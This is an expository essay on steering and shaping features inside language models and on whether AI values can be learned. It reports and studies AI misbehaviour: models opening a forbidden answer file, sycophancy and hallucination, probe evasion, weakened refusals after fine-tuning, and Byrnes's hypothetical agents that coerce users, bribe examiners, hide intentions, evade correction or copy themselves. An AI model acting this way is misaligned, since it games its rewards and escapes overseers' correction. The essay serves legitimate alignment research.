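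### Directions that people can read and change

Data and architecture influence features before or during training, but researchers can also look for a feature in the trained network and change it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example with three artificial neurons. Researchers average the network's activations on many texts about cats, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). If each neuron is treated as a dimension, these numbers define a direction that stands for cats. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average for texts without the concept, so that the direction reflects only the difference.

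Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the network runs. If the activations are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), adding the cat direction twice gives (1.8, 0.5, 0.8), and later layers respond as if the text were much more about cats. Subtracting the direction has the opposite effect.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

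Edits can also be more precise. According to Techno-Science's *Researchers probe an AI’s brain and manipulate its response*, researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS the sum −2 + 3 × −4 and replaced its internal code for 3 with the code for 8. The model answered −34, the correct result for the altered sum, instead of −14. Across 31 kinds of edit, answers changed as expected 90.3 percent of the time on average, though all the tasks were well defined.

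This gives designers direct control over a learned feature's strength, but they did not choose the feature and may not know what else depends on it.

### Steering during training

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (presenting made-up information as fact). Developers can subtract such a vector whenever the model answers. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning (further training of a trained model) and remove it afterwards.

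Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training reduces the pressure on the model to learn that trait. Suppose flattery is a single number, the training answers have a flattery of 1, and the model's own weights produce 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 1. If the added vector supplies 0.8, the weights have to supply only 0.2, and only that 0.2 remains when developers remove the vector.

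Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Training on new facts can also teach a model to state things it is unsure of, because new facts and invented ones are both outside what it has learned. The model answered about 6 percent of questions on these facts correctly before fine-tuning and 93 percent afterwards, but it also hallucinated more.

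Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its earlier level. Subtracting the vector after training lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent, while preventative steering left it at 79 percent. Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

An independent audit found more serious limits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised their scores for the trait to between 89 and 100 percent. The table shows the scores after the strongest preventative steering they tried:

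| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Steering with the hallucination vector had a much larger effect on how often harmful requests succeeded. On one standard set of these requests, the success rate fell from 61 to 22 percent for the Llama model, from 72 to 4 percent for the smaller Qwen model, and from 91 to 6 percent for the larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented most of this damage.

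Safety tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy steering. For the larger Qwen model, the score for harmful answers fell from 67 to 61 percent on one test, but compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent on another. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may partly explain the difference in how well the method worked. But the audit shows that a direction named after one trait can affect others, even when the change is welcome.

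### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes an unwanted concept instead of adding it. If h is the list of activations and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the program replaces h with

h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2, and subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The program removes this component both when computing the model's answer and when computing the gradients, so training can't lower the error by using that direction. The method can also remove several directions at once.

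*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with preventative steering and other methods in nine experiments. Each experiment used training data that displayed one trait the researchers wanted a model to learn and one they did not. In one experiment, the data consisted of harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. Training on narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, a problem known as emergent misalignment.

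On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were better than concept ablation at balancing keeping the wanted trait against suppressing the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting involves instructing the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then dropping the instruction afterwards. However, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often preserved less of the wanted one.

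Riché and colleagues also proposed their own method. They train a small set of extra weights to produce only the unwanted trait, attach these to the model but keep them fixed during the main training, and then discard them. This method had the best average results, but the uncertainty was too large to tell how much better it was.

The more successful methods all supply the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. Concept ablation removes one way of producing the trait but leaves the training error in place. That may explain its weaker results, although the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

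### Choosing where a feature will form

Alex Turner pointed out that nobody knows in advance where a network will represent trees. He later helped develop gradient routing, which partly gets around this problem by letting designers decide which part of a network learns from which examples (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient Routing*).

The network computes its answer as usual. When the gradients flow back, the program multiplies them by a mask that the designers have supplied for that example:

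gradient used = mask × ordinary gradient

A mask value of 1 lets a part of the network learn from the example, and 0 prevents it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California," they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 except those passing through the first activation in each layer. After training, the word most closely associated with this activation was "California," followed by related words such as "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento," even though the researchers had restricted the gradients only for "California." Adding to this activation made the model write about California.

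Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Once part of a network has learned something useful, that part also helps with similar examples, so other parts have less need to learn it. Absorption is useful when designers can't label every relevant example, but it means training still determines how broad the feature becomes.

The team also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a larger model, with 700 million adjustable numbers. They routed 20 words such as "virus" and "RNA" to a small group of neurons and then deleted the group. At first, the deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than its predictions of virology. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage. The team then trained the model on two virology texts to see whether the knowledge would come back easily. Its prediction error remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion on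 virology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

In a third experiment, an agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to go to the diamond, but the reward distinguished the two squares only some of the time, and the agent could tell when. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that avoided the ghost when the reward distinguished the squares and otherwise went to the ghost if it was nearby. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, and the designers could switch off the second part. When the reward identified 5 percent of squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision.

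Routing comes closer to direct control than changing the data does, because designers choose before training where a feature will be located. But the results depend heavily on which examples they route, where they send them and how strongly. In a test on children's stories, the model also got worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and the decline grew with the amount of routed data. The grid experiment is very simple, and switching off part of a larger agent might leave it unable to act sensibly.

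### Goodfire's proposal to choose what each example teaches

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding neural networks, wants to combine such methods into a general approach to training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches the model both mathematics and pirate speech. Goodfire would split each update into labeled parts and keep only the parts that teach mathematics.

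To see what an example would teach, the company calculates a score for each feature at each word and averages the scores over the text:

feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)

A large score means the update strongly affects the feature. A person could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the program would find the relevant features by their labels. Goodfire also imagines a language model reading every example and applying written principles to determine what the trained model should learn from it.

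Goodfire says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the network learns the same thing another way. In the flattery example, blocking one direction leaves the model's flattery at 0 while the training answers have 1, so training keeps changing any other weights that reduce the difference. As a principle, Goodfire avoids working against gradient descent, and it names preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among its inspirations.

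*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a similar problem with steering that developers have written permanently into a model's weights. Further training left these changes in place, but the old behavior sometimes returned. The experiments did not test how, though a natural explanation is that the behavior came back through another route in the network.

Goodfire also claims to be "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson," because its method puts more computation into learning and doesn't write human rules into the network. That is plausible if programs can label the features and select among them, since the method could then improve with more computation. People would still decide that pirate speech is unwanted, but Sutton's lesson isn't about goals. However, the filter could discard something the model needs, much as HOG discarded information that detectors needed.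 Goodfire's essay offers only an expectation that the approach will gain from scale, which experiments would need to test.

### Does it work outside the pirate example?

Goodfire's first large demonstration, described in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. The probes read the model's activations and flag claims that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim. Other probes score its withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise those scores, without selecting parts of the gradient.

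The combined system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from leaving corrections in the text, which seems to make the model hallucinate less in what it writes next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring but no new training, the original model produced roughly 31 percent fewer hallucinations. Much of the combined system's reduction therefore came from checking the model's answers as it wrote them, more than from any lasting change in what it learned.

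The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve simply by making fewer claims. Rewards from the probes were about 90 times cheaper than having Google's Gemini model check the claims with a web search. But Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the final results, so any consistent errors it made could affect both.

If training penalizes a pattern that a probe detects as bad, the model may keep the bad behavior and change the pattern instead. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this well-known danger about Goodfire's plans. To prevent it, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward just by altering its own activations. The probes still worked on the trained model afterwards.

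A small Stanford student project had a less encouraging result. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added a reading from a sycophancy vector to a model's reward. The reading fell sharply, but sycophancy in the model's answers, as scored by a separate language model, did not change significantly. Carneiro tested only one setup and does not claim that such rewards generally fail.

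In November 2026 Goodfire announced a method that rewards models for reaching an answer in the right way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which models solving mathematics puzzles had access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and a penalty from a probe reduced this to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the penalized model looked at the answers less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the model trained without the penalty. Goodfire accepts that such penalties can shift a pattern so that the probe no longer detects it, but says that recalibrating the probe can find it again.

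Goodfire has a financial interest in these results. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and it rents its tools to other AI companies. TIME, which published Booth's report, had exclusive access to the paper before publication. One of TIME's owners runs Salesforce, a Goodfire investor. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who studies the internals of language models, told TIME that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the effort of identifying the patterns.

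### Larger models may be easier to read and harder to steer

The clearest loss for designers is a complete list of what a system can take into account. The designer of the spam filter could read all three features in the code. A learned network has no such list, so a researcher who finds one unwanted feature can't assume there are no others.

Recent work offers some hope of recovering part of the list. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 70 percent of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent. In a newer model with 32 billion adjustable numbers, preliminary checks suggest that about 90 percent of "neuron poles," the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*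 that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures don't measure the same thing, so the rise overstates the progress.

Even when people can tell what a neuron responds to, they may not know what the network does with it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warns that a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it is active together with others. HOG's designers had the same problem on a much smaller scale, since they knew what each number measured but couldn't tell from that what combinations of the numbers would lead to.

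Designers can control a feature's strength more easily than the full list of features, at least for features that researchers have found. But larger models may resist this kind of steering more. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Llama 3.3, a December 2024 model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, could already recover from steering, for example by breaking off an answer that had been pulled off topic and returning to the question. The post argues that this ability could develop quickly and calls for tests on larger models. The audit by Tang and colleagues doesn't settle whether larger models resist steering more. Preventative steering reduced sycophancy less in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, but reduced hallucination more. Tang and colleagues also chose the larger model's layers by scaling up from the smaller one instead of testing which worked best.

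Goodfire expects the opposite trend, that larger models will represent concepts more cleanly and so respond better to its methods. Its November experiments used models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones, so they can't show whether this is true.

Designers' control over salience may depend as much on the kind of feature as on the size of the model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which are networks trained on human judgments to score the behavior of other models. Simple biases, such as favoring answers because of their length or position, could be reduced using a single direction in the activations, but sycophancy resisted this treatment. Length is easy to define and measure, while recognizing sycophancy requires judging whether an answer agrees with the user because the user is right.

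## Does the argument carry over from features to values?

The argument about control ends with the claim that people will be no more able to write down an agent's values than they were to write down how a Samoyed differs from a wolf. Sutton didn't go that far in *The Bitter Lesson*, which is only about performance, but others have. The comparison works in some ways. Its main weakness is that training selects features by how well they serve an objective people have already chosen, while the objective itself is supposed to express values.

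### The case for learning values

Suppose a company forbids its AI health coach to reveal the user's illnesses. The rule works until the user collapses and a paramedic asks what medicines they take. The company adds an exception for emergencies, then has to define an emergency and decide whether the coach should also answer a worried brother on the phone. The designer of the hand-built spam filter had the same problem with links, which may be suspicious only when they come from strangers. Both the company and the designer can fix only the failures they notice.

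The difficulty remains with broader principles. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that someone still has to turn a call for honest, harmless and helpful AI into criteria for training and testing, and that the criteria may have gaps.

Sutton thinks AI should learn values as children do. In an interview with IBM, he said that good parents pass on kindness, fairness and cooperation by example, rather than just setting strict rules and expecting obedience. He expects AI to learn the same way, and warned that treating AI as an enemy could give it reasons to resist people.

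Children are a weaker precedent than they seem. If Byrnes is right about the brain, a child who copies a kind parent has inborn social drives, such as a desire for approval. An AI has no such drives unless its training supplies them.

Some participants in online debates about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend) apply the bitter lesson to morality. In their view, human values look hopelessly complex because people count everything an adult has come to care about, as well as the simpler process that produced it. People don't usually judge the complexity of vision this way. AlexNet has millions of adjustable numbers, but a short paper can describe its layout and training procedure. If a fairly simple process can also produce good values from the right data, developers may be better placed than evolution was, because they can choose the data.

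That is a good reason to doubt that anyone has to write out human values in full. But developers still need some way to tell which data are right and whether training has succeeded.

### More computation serves whatever objective it has

AlexNet learned edge filters because they helped it match the labels. The labels existed before the filters, so they provided an independent test of whether a filter was useful. Developers who leave values to training must still choose an objective, and any objective already favors some values over others. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent as working out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward," but deciding what to reward is a separate task.

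This job is easy to miss in games because the rules settle it. Suppose DeepMind had rewarded AlphaZero for losing at chess. The same network and search would presumably have become expert at getting checkmated, and more computation would have made them better at it. Nothing in the training would have indicated a mistake. The learned features would have changed too. AlphaZero learned to value a queen highly because it helps a player win, and a queen would be much less useful to a player trying to lose.

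The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a general version of this point. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Sutton's own work gives the thesis some support. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites an argument that maximizing a single signal very effectively could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. Its examples of signals include profit and exam results. If maximizing either one could produce a broadly intelligent agent, the agent's intelligence would not determine which of them it pursued.

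The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. A system trained on human writing might quite reliably end up with roughly human priorities, but those priorities would come from the writing, not from the amount of computation.

### An error that more data does not reduce

In the invented example used earlier to explain the bitter lesson, learned features had an error rate of 1000/n after n examples, which falls toward zero. For values, training can count errors only against a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A simple version of the real error is

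error = g + c/n

where g is the gap between the proxy and what people meant, and c/n is the part that shrinks with more examples. Suppose g is 0.2 and c is again 1000. Suppose also that a set of hand-written rules, with a few weights fitted to data, has an error rate of 0.4 + 10/n.

| Examples | Learned values, measured by the proxy | Learned values, real error | Written rules, real error |
|---|---|---|---|
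| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.405 |
| 4,950 | 0.202 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

Learned values outperform the written rules at 4,950 examples, so the pattern from vision can repeat. But the learned system still gets a fifth of cases wrong no matter how much data it receives, while developers who check it against the proxy see an error close to zero.

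Treating g as fixed may be too optimistic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that more capable models can exploit subtler flaws in a proxy. For example, even a model that isn't deceptive might, when asked to speed up a program, write sophisticated code that passes all the developers' tests but fails on an input they didn't test.

Mathematics is an exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and success means passing a sound proof checker, the proxy is the same as the aim and g is zero. Chess is similar, but few of the things people want from an AI can be checked this way.

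### Many requirements instead of one proxy

Driving is a more typical case. People want a car to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to express that fully as a formula. One proxy is to imitate human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that many people roll through stop signs, so a perfect imitator would too. A less obvious problem is that averaging over all driving gives rare dangers very little weight.

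Suppose hazards make up 1 in 10,000 driving situations, and two models have these losses on a scale from 0 (best) to 1:

| | Ordinary driving | Hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.2001 |
| Model B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.2100 |

Model A has the better average, because its tiny advantage on ordinary roads outweighs its terrible record with hazards. Recording more human driving wouldn't change this, because hazards would be just as rare in the new data.

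Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose using many proxies, each representing one requirement. A requirement consists of a loss ℓ (a way to score errors), a set of situations D, and a highest acceptable loss τ. The aim is to find the model h that minimizes

P[average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ]

where P is the probability that h fails a requirement picked at random. If the limits are 0.25 for ordinary driving and 0.20 for hazards, model B meets both and model A fails one. Model A gets no credit for doing even better on ordinary roads, since it has already met that requirement.

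They call this framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on training examples carries over to new ones. Aligned-PAC is about when success on the requirements used in training carries over to new requirements. In the equation above, g would then depend on how many requirements developers use and how well these cover what people want.

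The theory is most developed for checking a finished model. Suppose developers want evidence that a model misses by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of requirements. They can draw 120 new requirements at random and test the model on 35 fresh examples of each. By one of the paper's theorems, a model that falls short of the standard has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 120 tests.

Another theorem shows why extra examples can't replace extra requirements. To estimate how much worse a model does on requirements in general than on those used in training, developers may need a number of new requirements proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the estimate. Halving that error takes four times as many requirements, even if developers know the model's exact score on each.

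There are fewer results about training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to requirements that earlier models failed, and picks one of the models at random whenever the system runs. They prove that it can satisfy every training requirement, on average over the random choice of model. The proof assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements by some margin, and that ordinary training comes close to the best possible result for any weighting. It doesn't show that the models will meet new requirements, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as the main open question.

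The assumption that one model can satisfy everybody is reasonable for stop signs and hazards but much less so for values, because people make conflicting demands. The health coach can't tell a worried brother everything and also protect the user's privacy.

Someone also has to decide which requirements belong in the collection and how often each should come up. Adding many near-copies of one requirement would give it more weight without covering anything new. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it helps train. The framework offers a way to reduce g if people can recognize good requirements one at a time. That seems easier than writing a single formula for good behavior, but it still depends on human judgment about what matters.

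### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton want an agent's rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from the results of its actions in the environment, including reports from the people affected. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of their answers, and Silver and Sutton object that experts give these opinions before anyone has seen the consequences. An expert might reject an unusual cake recipe that people would have enjoyed, so an agent trained on the expert's ratings could never discover it. A grounded reward for the recipe could be whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty.

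A single grounded signal would make a poor objective for a general assistant, so they suggest that a neural network should choose and combine signals to suit each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns to increase this reward, while a second learning process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. If the coach rewards only steps and has the user walking at midnight, the user complains, and the second process can raise the weight on sleep. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from experience.

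Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit, because people could correct a bad reward as its effects appeared. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns all the Earth's resources into them. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the reward would change when people showed concern, long before that happened. An agent that keeps learning could also detect that it was causing distress and adapt. AI might also improve itself more slowly, because experiments in the real world take time.

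They also acknowledge risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene with agents that act on their own for long periods, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They compare correcting a reward to people revising the goals they set each other, which comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

Silver and Sutton take the difference between features and values seriously. They contrast games, which have precisely defined rewards, with real problems, whose many rewards seem ill-defined, and in their proposal users continue to help choose the objective. But user satisfaction is itself a proxy. A coach rewarded for it may have an incentive to change what satisfies the user, as in Everitt and colleagues' analysis of the system that picks posts.

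### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but disputes that anyone knows how to make them care about people. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI fitness coach could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the coach could attach it to a paint shaker. A language tutor rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

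Byrnes argues that adding the user's feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. He pictures Silver and Sutton's second learning process as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that set the weights on 100 signals. If every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, he argues, a clever way to choose among them doesn't help.

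Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and try again with a different reward. He expects this to work for a while and make plenty of money. But an agent that is good enough at planning will plan around being corrected, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions or copy itself somewhere else.

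One reply is that an agent would form its values while it was still too weak to coerce anyone. If it tried, people would give it bad feedback, and it would learn not to. Byrnes would probably answer that an agent judges new plans by a learned estimate of reward, which can be wrong for plans unlike any it has tried. People can correct the estimate after the agent acts, but for some plans, such as escaping or rewriting its own reward, that would be too late.

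Another reply is that companies may have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't very useful. A commenter on Byrnes's post leaned toward this view, citing the behavior of OpenAI's o3 model. Byrnes agreed that ordinary corrections would probably fix o3's dishonesty, but he is concerned about future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much larger role.

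Silver made a more modest case in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He did not claim to have the answers and said that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. He thought a system with the overall goal of human well-being that responded to signs of distress might be more adaptable than current AI, and therefore safer.

Byrnes makes a strong case that Silver and Sutton have not described a safe reward. It is harder to establish his further claim that, without new techniques, a powerful agent of this kind that seemed nice would almost certainly be pretending. The paint shaker example shows what a reward permits, but agents don't always pursue what their designers rewarded, as CoinRun demonstrated. Byrnes himself notes that many people avoid addictive drugs that their brain's reward system would favor. An agent's learned goals could likewise be safer than its reward, though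 he sees no reason to expect errors in the learned goals to cancel out errors in the reward.

Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the agent's motive to take control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people can be both very capable and kind. He is no less worried, however, and in July 2026 he published a Q&A called *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*.

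### Recognizing what people value

An agent can know what people value without caring about it. Knowing what people value is a matter of prediction, so the argument for learned features should carry over well. What people write, buy, praise and complain about provides plenty of data, and a system that misjudges what someone wants will make wrong predictions that training can correct. A large model trained on such data will probably understand human values better than any list of rules could describe them.

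The natural-abstraction argument gives a further reason for optimism. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form from the same data because it summarizes the data well. "Tree" is a likely example. If "human well-being" is another, an AI should form a similar concept without anyone having to define it.

Speech and chess offer some support. Filters that started out random ended up spaced much like the mel scale, and AlphaZero arrived at something close to the usual piece values without seeing a human game. But AlphaZero had the same aim as human players, and the speech network learned to produce human transcripts. This kind of agreement may depend on similar goals as well as on the structure of the world.

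Whether the argument carries over also depends on the data. A system that studied modern people might well form a concept of human well-being, but there is no reason to expect that of one that studied only rocks and weather. A system that studied only medieval people might not arrive at modern values. This is not a serious obstacle for language models, because their training data includes a great deal of text in which modern people discuss what they care about.

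### Being moved by it

Byrnes explains the difference between knowing and caring with the example of Ahmed, who is standing in line for ice cream. An observer learns what Ahmed wants and what he gets by waiting, but this gives the observer no reason to join the line unless they already want ice cream. Most people also have an inborn desire to fit in, so seeing someone they like in the line may make them want to join it. An agent without such a desire would only learn the facts. Byrnes also gives the example of hunters, who think about what their prey wants without caring whether the prey gets it.

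To make an agent care about people, developers have to connect its motivation to the concept of what is good for people. As with Turner's AI that values trees, they would first have to locate that concept in the network. But the network will also contain similar concepts, such as what people approve of and what they say they want. These usually agree with what is good for people, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training, so rewards from ordinary situations may not distinguish between the concepts.

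The same issue comes up in online debates about natural abstractions. Skeptics compare AI training with evolution, which produced people who care about a complicated mixture of things instead of any one concept that describes their environment well. Others answer that people pick up most of their values from their surroundings and culture, and that an AI could do the same. The skeptics can reply that people also know about stars and nation-states without trying to create as many as possible. Something has to determine which familiar concepts become goals, and in an AI that will probably be some combination of its design, rewards and instructions.

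The comparison with features is weaker here because experience corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than mistaken goals. If the maze agent drawn as a mouse mistakes a closed passage for an open one, it hits a wall and can learn from that. If it aims for the corner instead of the cheese, it reaches the corner and has succeeded by its own standard. Only a reward that distinguishes the corner from the cheese can correct that goal, and somebody has to supply that reward.

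Language models are a partial exception. A model that learns to predict what a person would write next also learns to write it. Learning how kind people respond can make the model's own responses kinder, without a separate step that connects knowledge to motivation. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that today's language models are as nice as they seem, but he adds several caveats, including that further reinforcement learning may weaken the effect.

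Sutton's preferred agents would not have this advantage, because they would learn mainly from their own experience. His critics could therefore accept his prediction about which systems will be most capable and still worry about the goals those systems will pursue.

Some writers draw a more pessimistic "second bitter lesson" from this. They expect people to give AI agents more and more freedom, until the agents best at getting copied spread, whatever their designers intended. Natural selection would then determine the agents' values. This could happen if agents controlled their own copying. As long as companies and users decide which systems to run, selection will favor whatever they choose. Their choices may not be good for everyone, but they are still human influence.

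### Deciding which standard is right

Even an agent that cared about what people value would need to know whose values to follow when people disagree, and whether to follow them when people are wrong. More data about human opinion can't settle these questions by itself. Silver and Sutton observe that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and that people moved beyond such ideas by testing them against the world. An AI trained on the moral opinions of a society that accepted slavery might have accepted it too. An experiment could measure how much slaves suffered, but someone would first have to decide that their suffering mattered.

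Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, may find the comparison with science more convincing. On their view, an AI that reasoned better than people might discover that some common moral beliefs are false, though it would still have to be motivated by what it found. If there are no moral facts, it is unclear what the AI would be discovering.

One proposal is to give an AI human-like social instincts, let it learn and reflect, and accept its conclusions, much as each generation leaves the world to the next. But later generations have been able to correct many of their predecessors' mistakes, while a very powerful AI might make a mistake that nobody could undo.

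Sutton would rather not have one standard for everybody. He considers "decentralized cooperation" more sustainable and robust than a common purpose, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). People with different values live and trade together, which makes this an attractive alternative to choosing a single set of values for AI. But it depends on each side having a reason to keep cooperating. Byrnes points out that Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade, but often profited more by killing or enslaving the people they met and taking what they had. He adds that people keep pets and look after aging parents without needing to profit from it, because they care about them.

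## What has happened where values were learned instead of programmed?

Reward functions have changed in much the same order as vision systems. At first people wrote the whole function by hand. Then they let a program learn the weights on features they had chosen, and later a network learned the features too. More recently, developers have gone back to writing down what they want, but in ordinary prose that a language model interprets.

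### Learning the weights from a driver

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng of Stanford University taught a program to drive a simulated car from examples of a person driving. A reward for driving is hard to write because drivers trade off speed, lane and distance without being able to say how much each one counts. Abbeel and Ng assumed that a driver's reward in any situation s is a weighted sum of features:

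R(s) = w·φ(s)

In inverse reinforcement learning, people choose the features φ, as in the hand-built spam filter, and the program infers the weights w by looking for a reward that would explain given behavior. The method is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behavior that earns it.

Suppose there are two features, being in the right-hand lane and being within a car's length of another vehicle, each 1 when true and 0 when false. In 100 seconds, the person spends 80 in the right-hand lane and 2 too close to another car. On its first attempt, the program spends 50 in that lane and 10 too close. With weights of 1 and −5, the person scores 80 − 10 = 70 and the program scores 50 − 50 = 0. The program looks for the weights, within a fixed overall size, that give the person the largest lead. It then trains a new driver to maximize the reward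 defined by those weights, and compares again.

The program doesn't need to find the person's true weights. It can stop when its totals for the features in φ match the person's, because two drivers with the same totals get the same score whatever the weights are. But this works only if φ includes everything the person cares about. If the person slows down near schools and no feature records schools, the program can match every total and still speed past one. The program also copies whatever it is shown. In one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the program learned to do the same.

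### Learning the whole reward from comparisons

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems without a hand-designed list of features. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. A backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles but easy to recognize, so a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot.

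The choices train a reward model, a network that gives a number to each moment of a clip. Adding up those numbers gives totals R_A and R_B for two clips, and the model's prediction of the person's choice is

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A's total is 3 and B's is 2, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 0.73. If the person picks B, training lowers A's total and raises B's in proportion to 0.73. If the person picks A, training raises A's total and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27. This is the spam filter's "score minus label" rule, applied to the difference between two clips. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn a high total, and the person compares clips of its latest attempts.

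Developers train chatbots in much the same way, except that people compare pairs of answers instead of clips. People still judge the behavior, but nobody decides which properties the reward depends on.

### When a means gets rewarded as an end

Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that thinks she likes vegetables will keep cooking them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives this example and shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can have very bad results.

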